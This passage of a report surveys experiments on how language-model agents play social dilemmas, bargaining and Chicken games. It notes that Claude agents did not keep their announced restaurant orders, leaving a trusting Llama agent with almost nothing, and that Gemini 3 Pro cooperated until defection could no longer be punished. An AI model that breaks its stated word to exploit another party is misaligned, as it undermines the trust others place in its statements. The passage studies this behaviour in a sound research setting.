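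The largest differences in payoff appeared in a game where diners split a restaurant bill equally. Each does better by ordering the expensive dish, but they get 3 each if everyone orders cheaply and only 2 each if nobody does. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents averaged 0.02, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. Llama tended to rely on the others' announced orders, and the others didn't keep to them. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. Llama did even worse when it announced last, because it had more announcements to rely on. Claude and GPT agents earned equal amounts when they played together, but only because all of them ordered the expensive dish.

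The announcements in this experiment were cheap talk, since nothing bound an agent to its word. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), a companion study of single games, assigned the announcements to the models and likewise imposed no penalty for breaking them. These experiments therefore didn't test how models would respond to a commitment they could verify. But they show that agents may disagree about whether a statement is a commitment, which could cause a collision even between agents with the same idea of fairness.

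In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), models faced high-stakes scenarios structured like standard games. Both agents cooperated in 77 percent of Chicken scenarios, compared with 47 percent of Prisoner's Dilemmas, apparently because the disastrous result of mutual aggression in Chicken deterred them. This is encouraging for single moves, but a commitment race begins when an agent can bind itself and expects the other to notice.

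Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, compared 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. One was the Nash demand game, in which two players each name a share and get nothing if the shares add up to more than the whole. When models played each other, their average demands in bargaining fell between 32 and 51 percent. Two demands in that range would rarely add up to more than the whole, although individual demands could still clash because these figures are averages. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

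Affonso also found that models responded differently to the end of a game. In the last of ten rounds, when nobody could punish a defection, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54 percent of the time through the ninth round, then stopped entirely. An opponent that knew only their behaviour in earlier rounds could easily mistake one kind of cooperation for the other. Each of the most advanced models played only once in each condition, so their individual figures are rough.

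Cooperation also changed in different directions as models improved, falling from 50.3 to 1.5 percent across successive small models from OpenAI and rising from 8.3 to 56.8 percent across Google's Gemini Flash models. An agent that settled its policy based on what it knew about one generation could therefore be badly wrong about the next.
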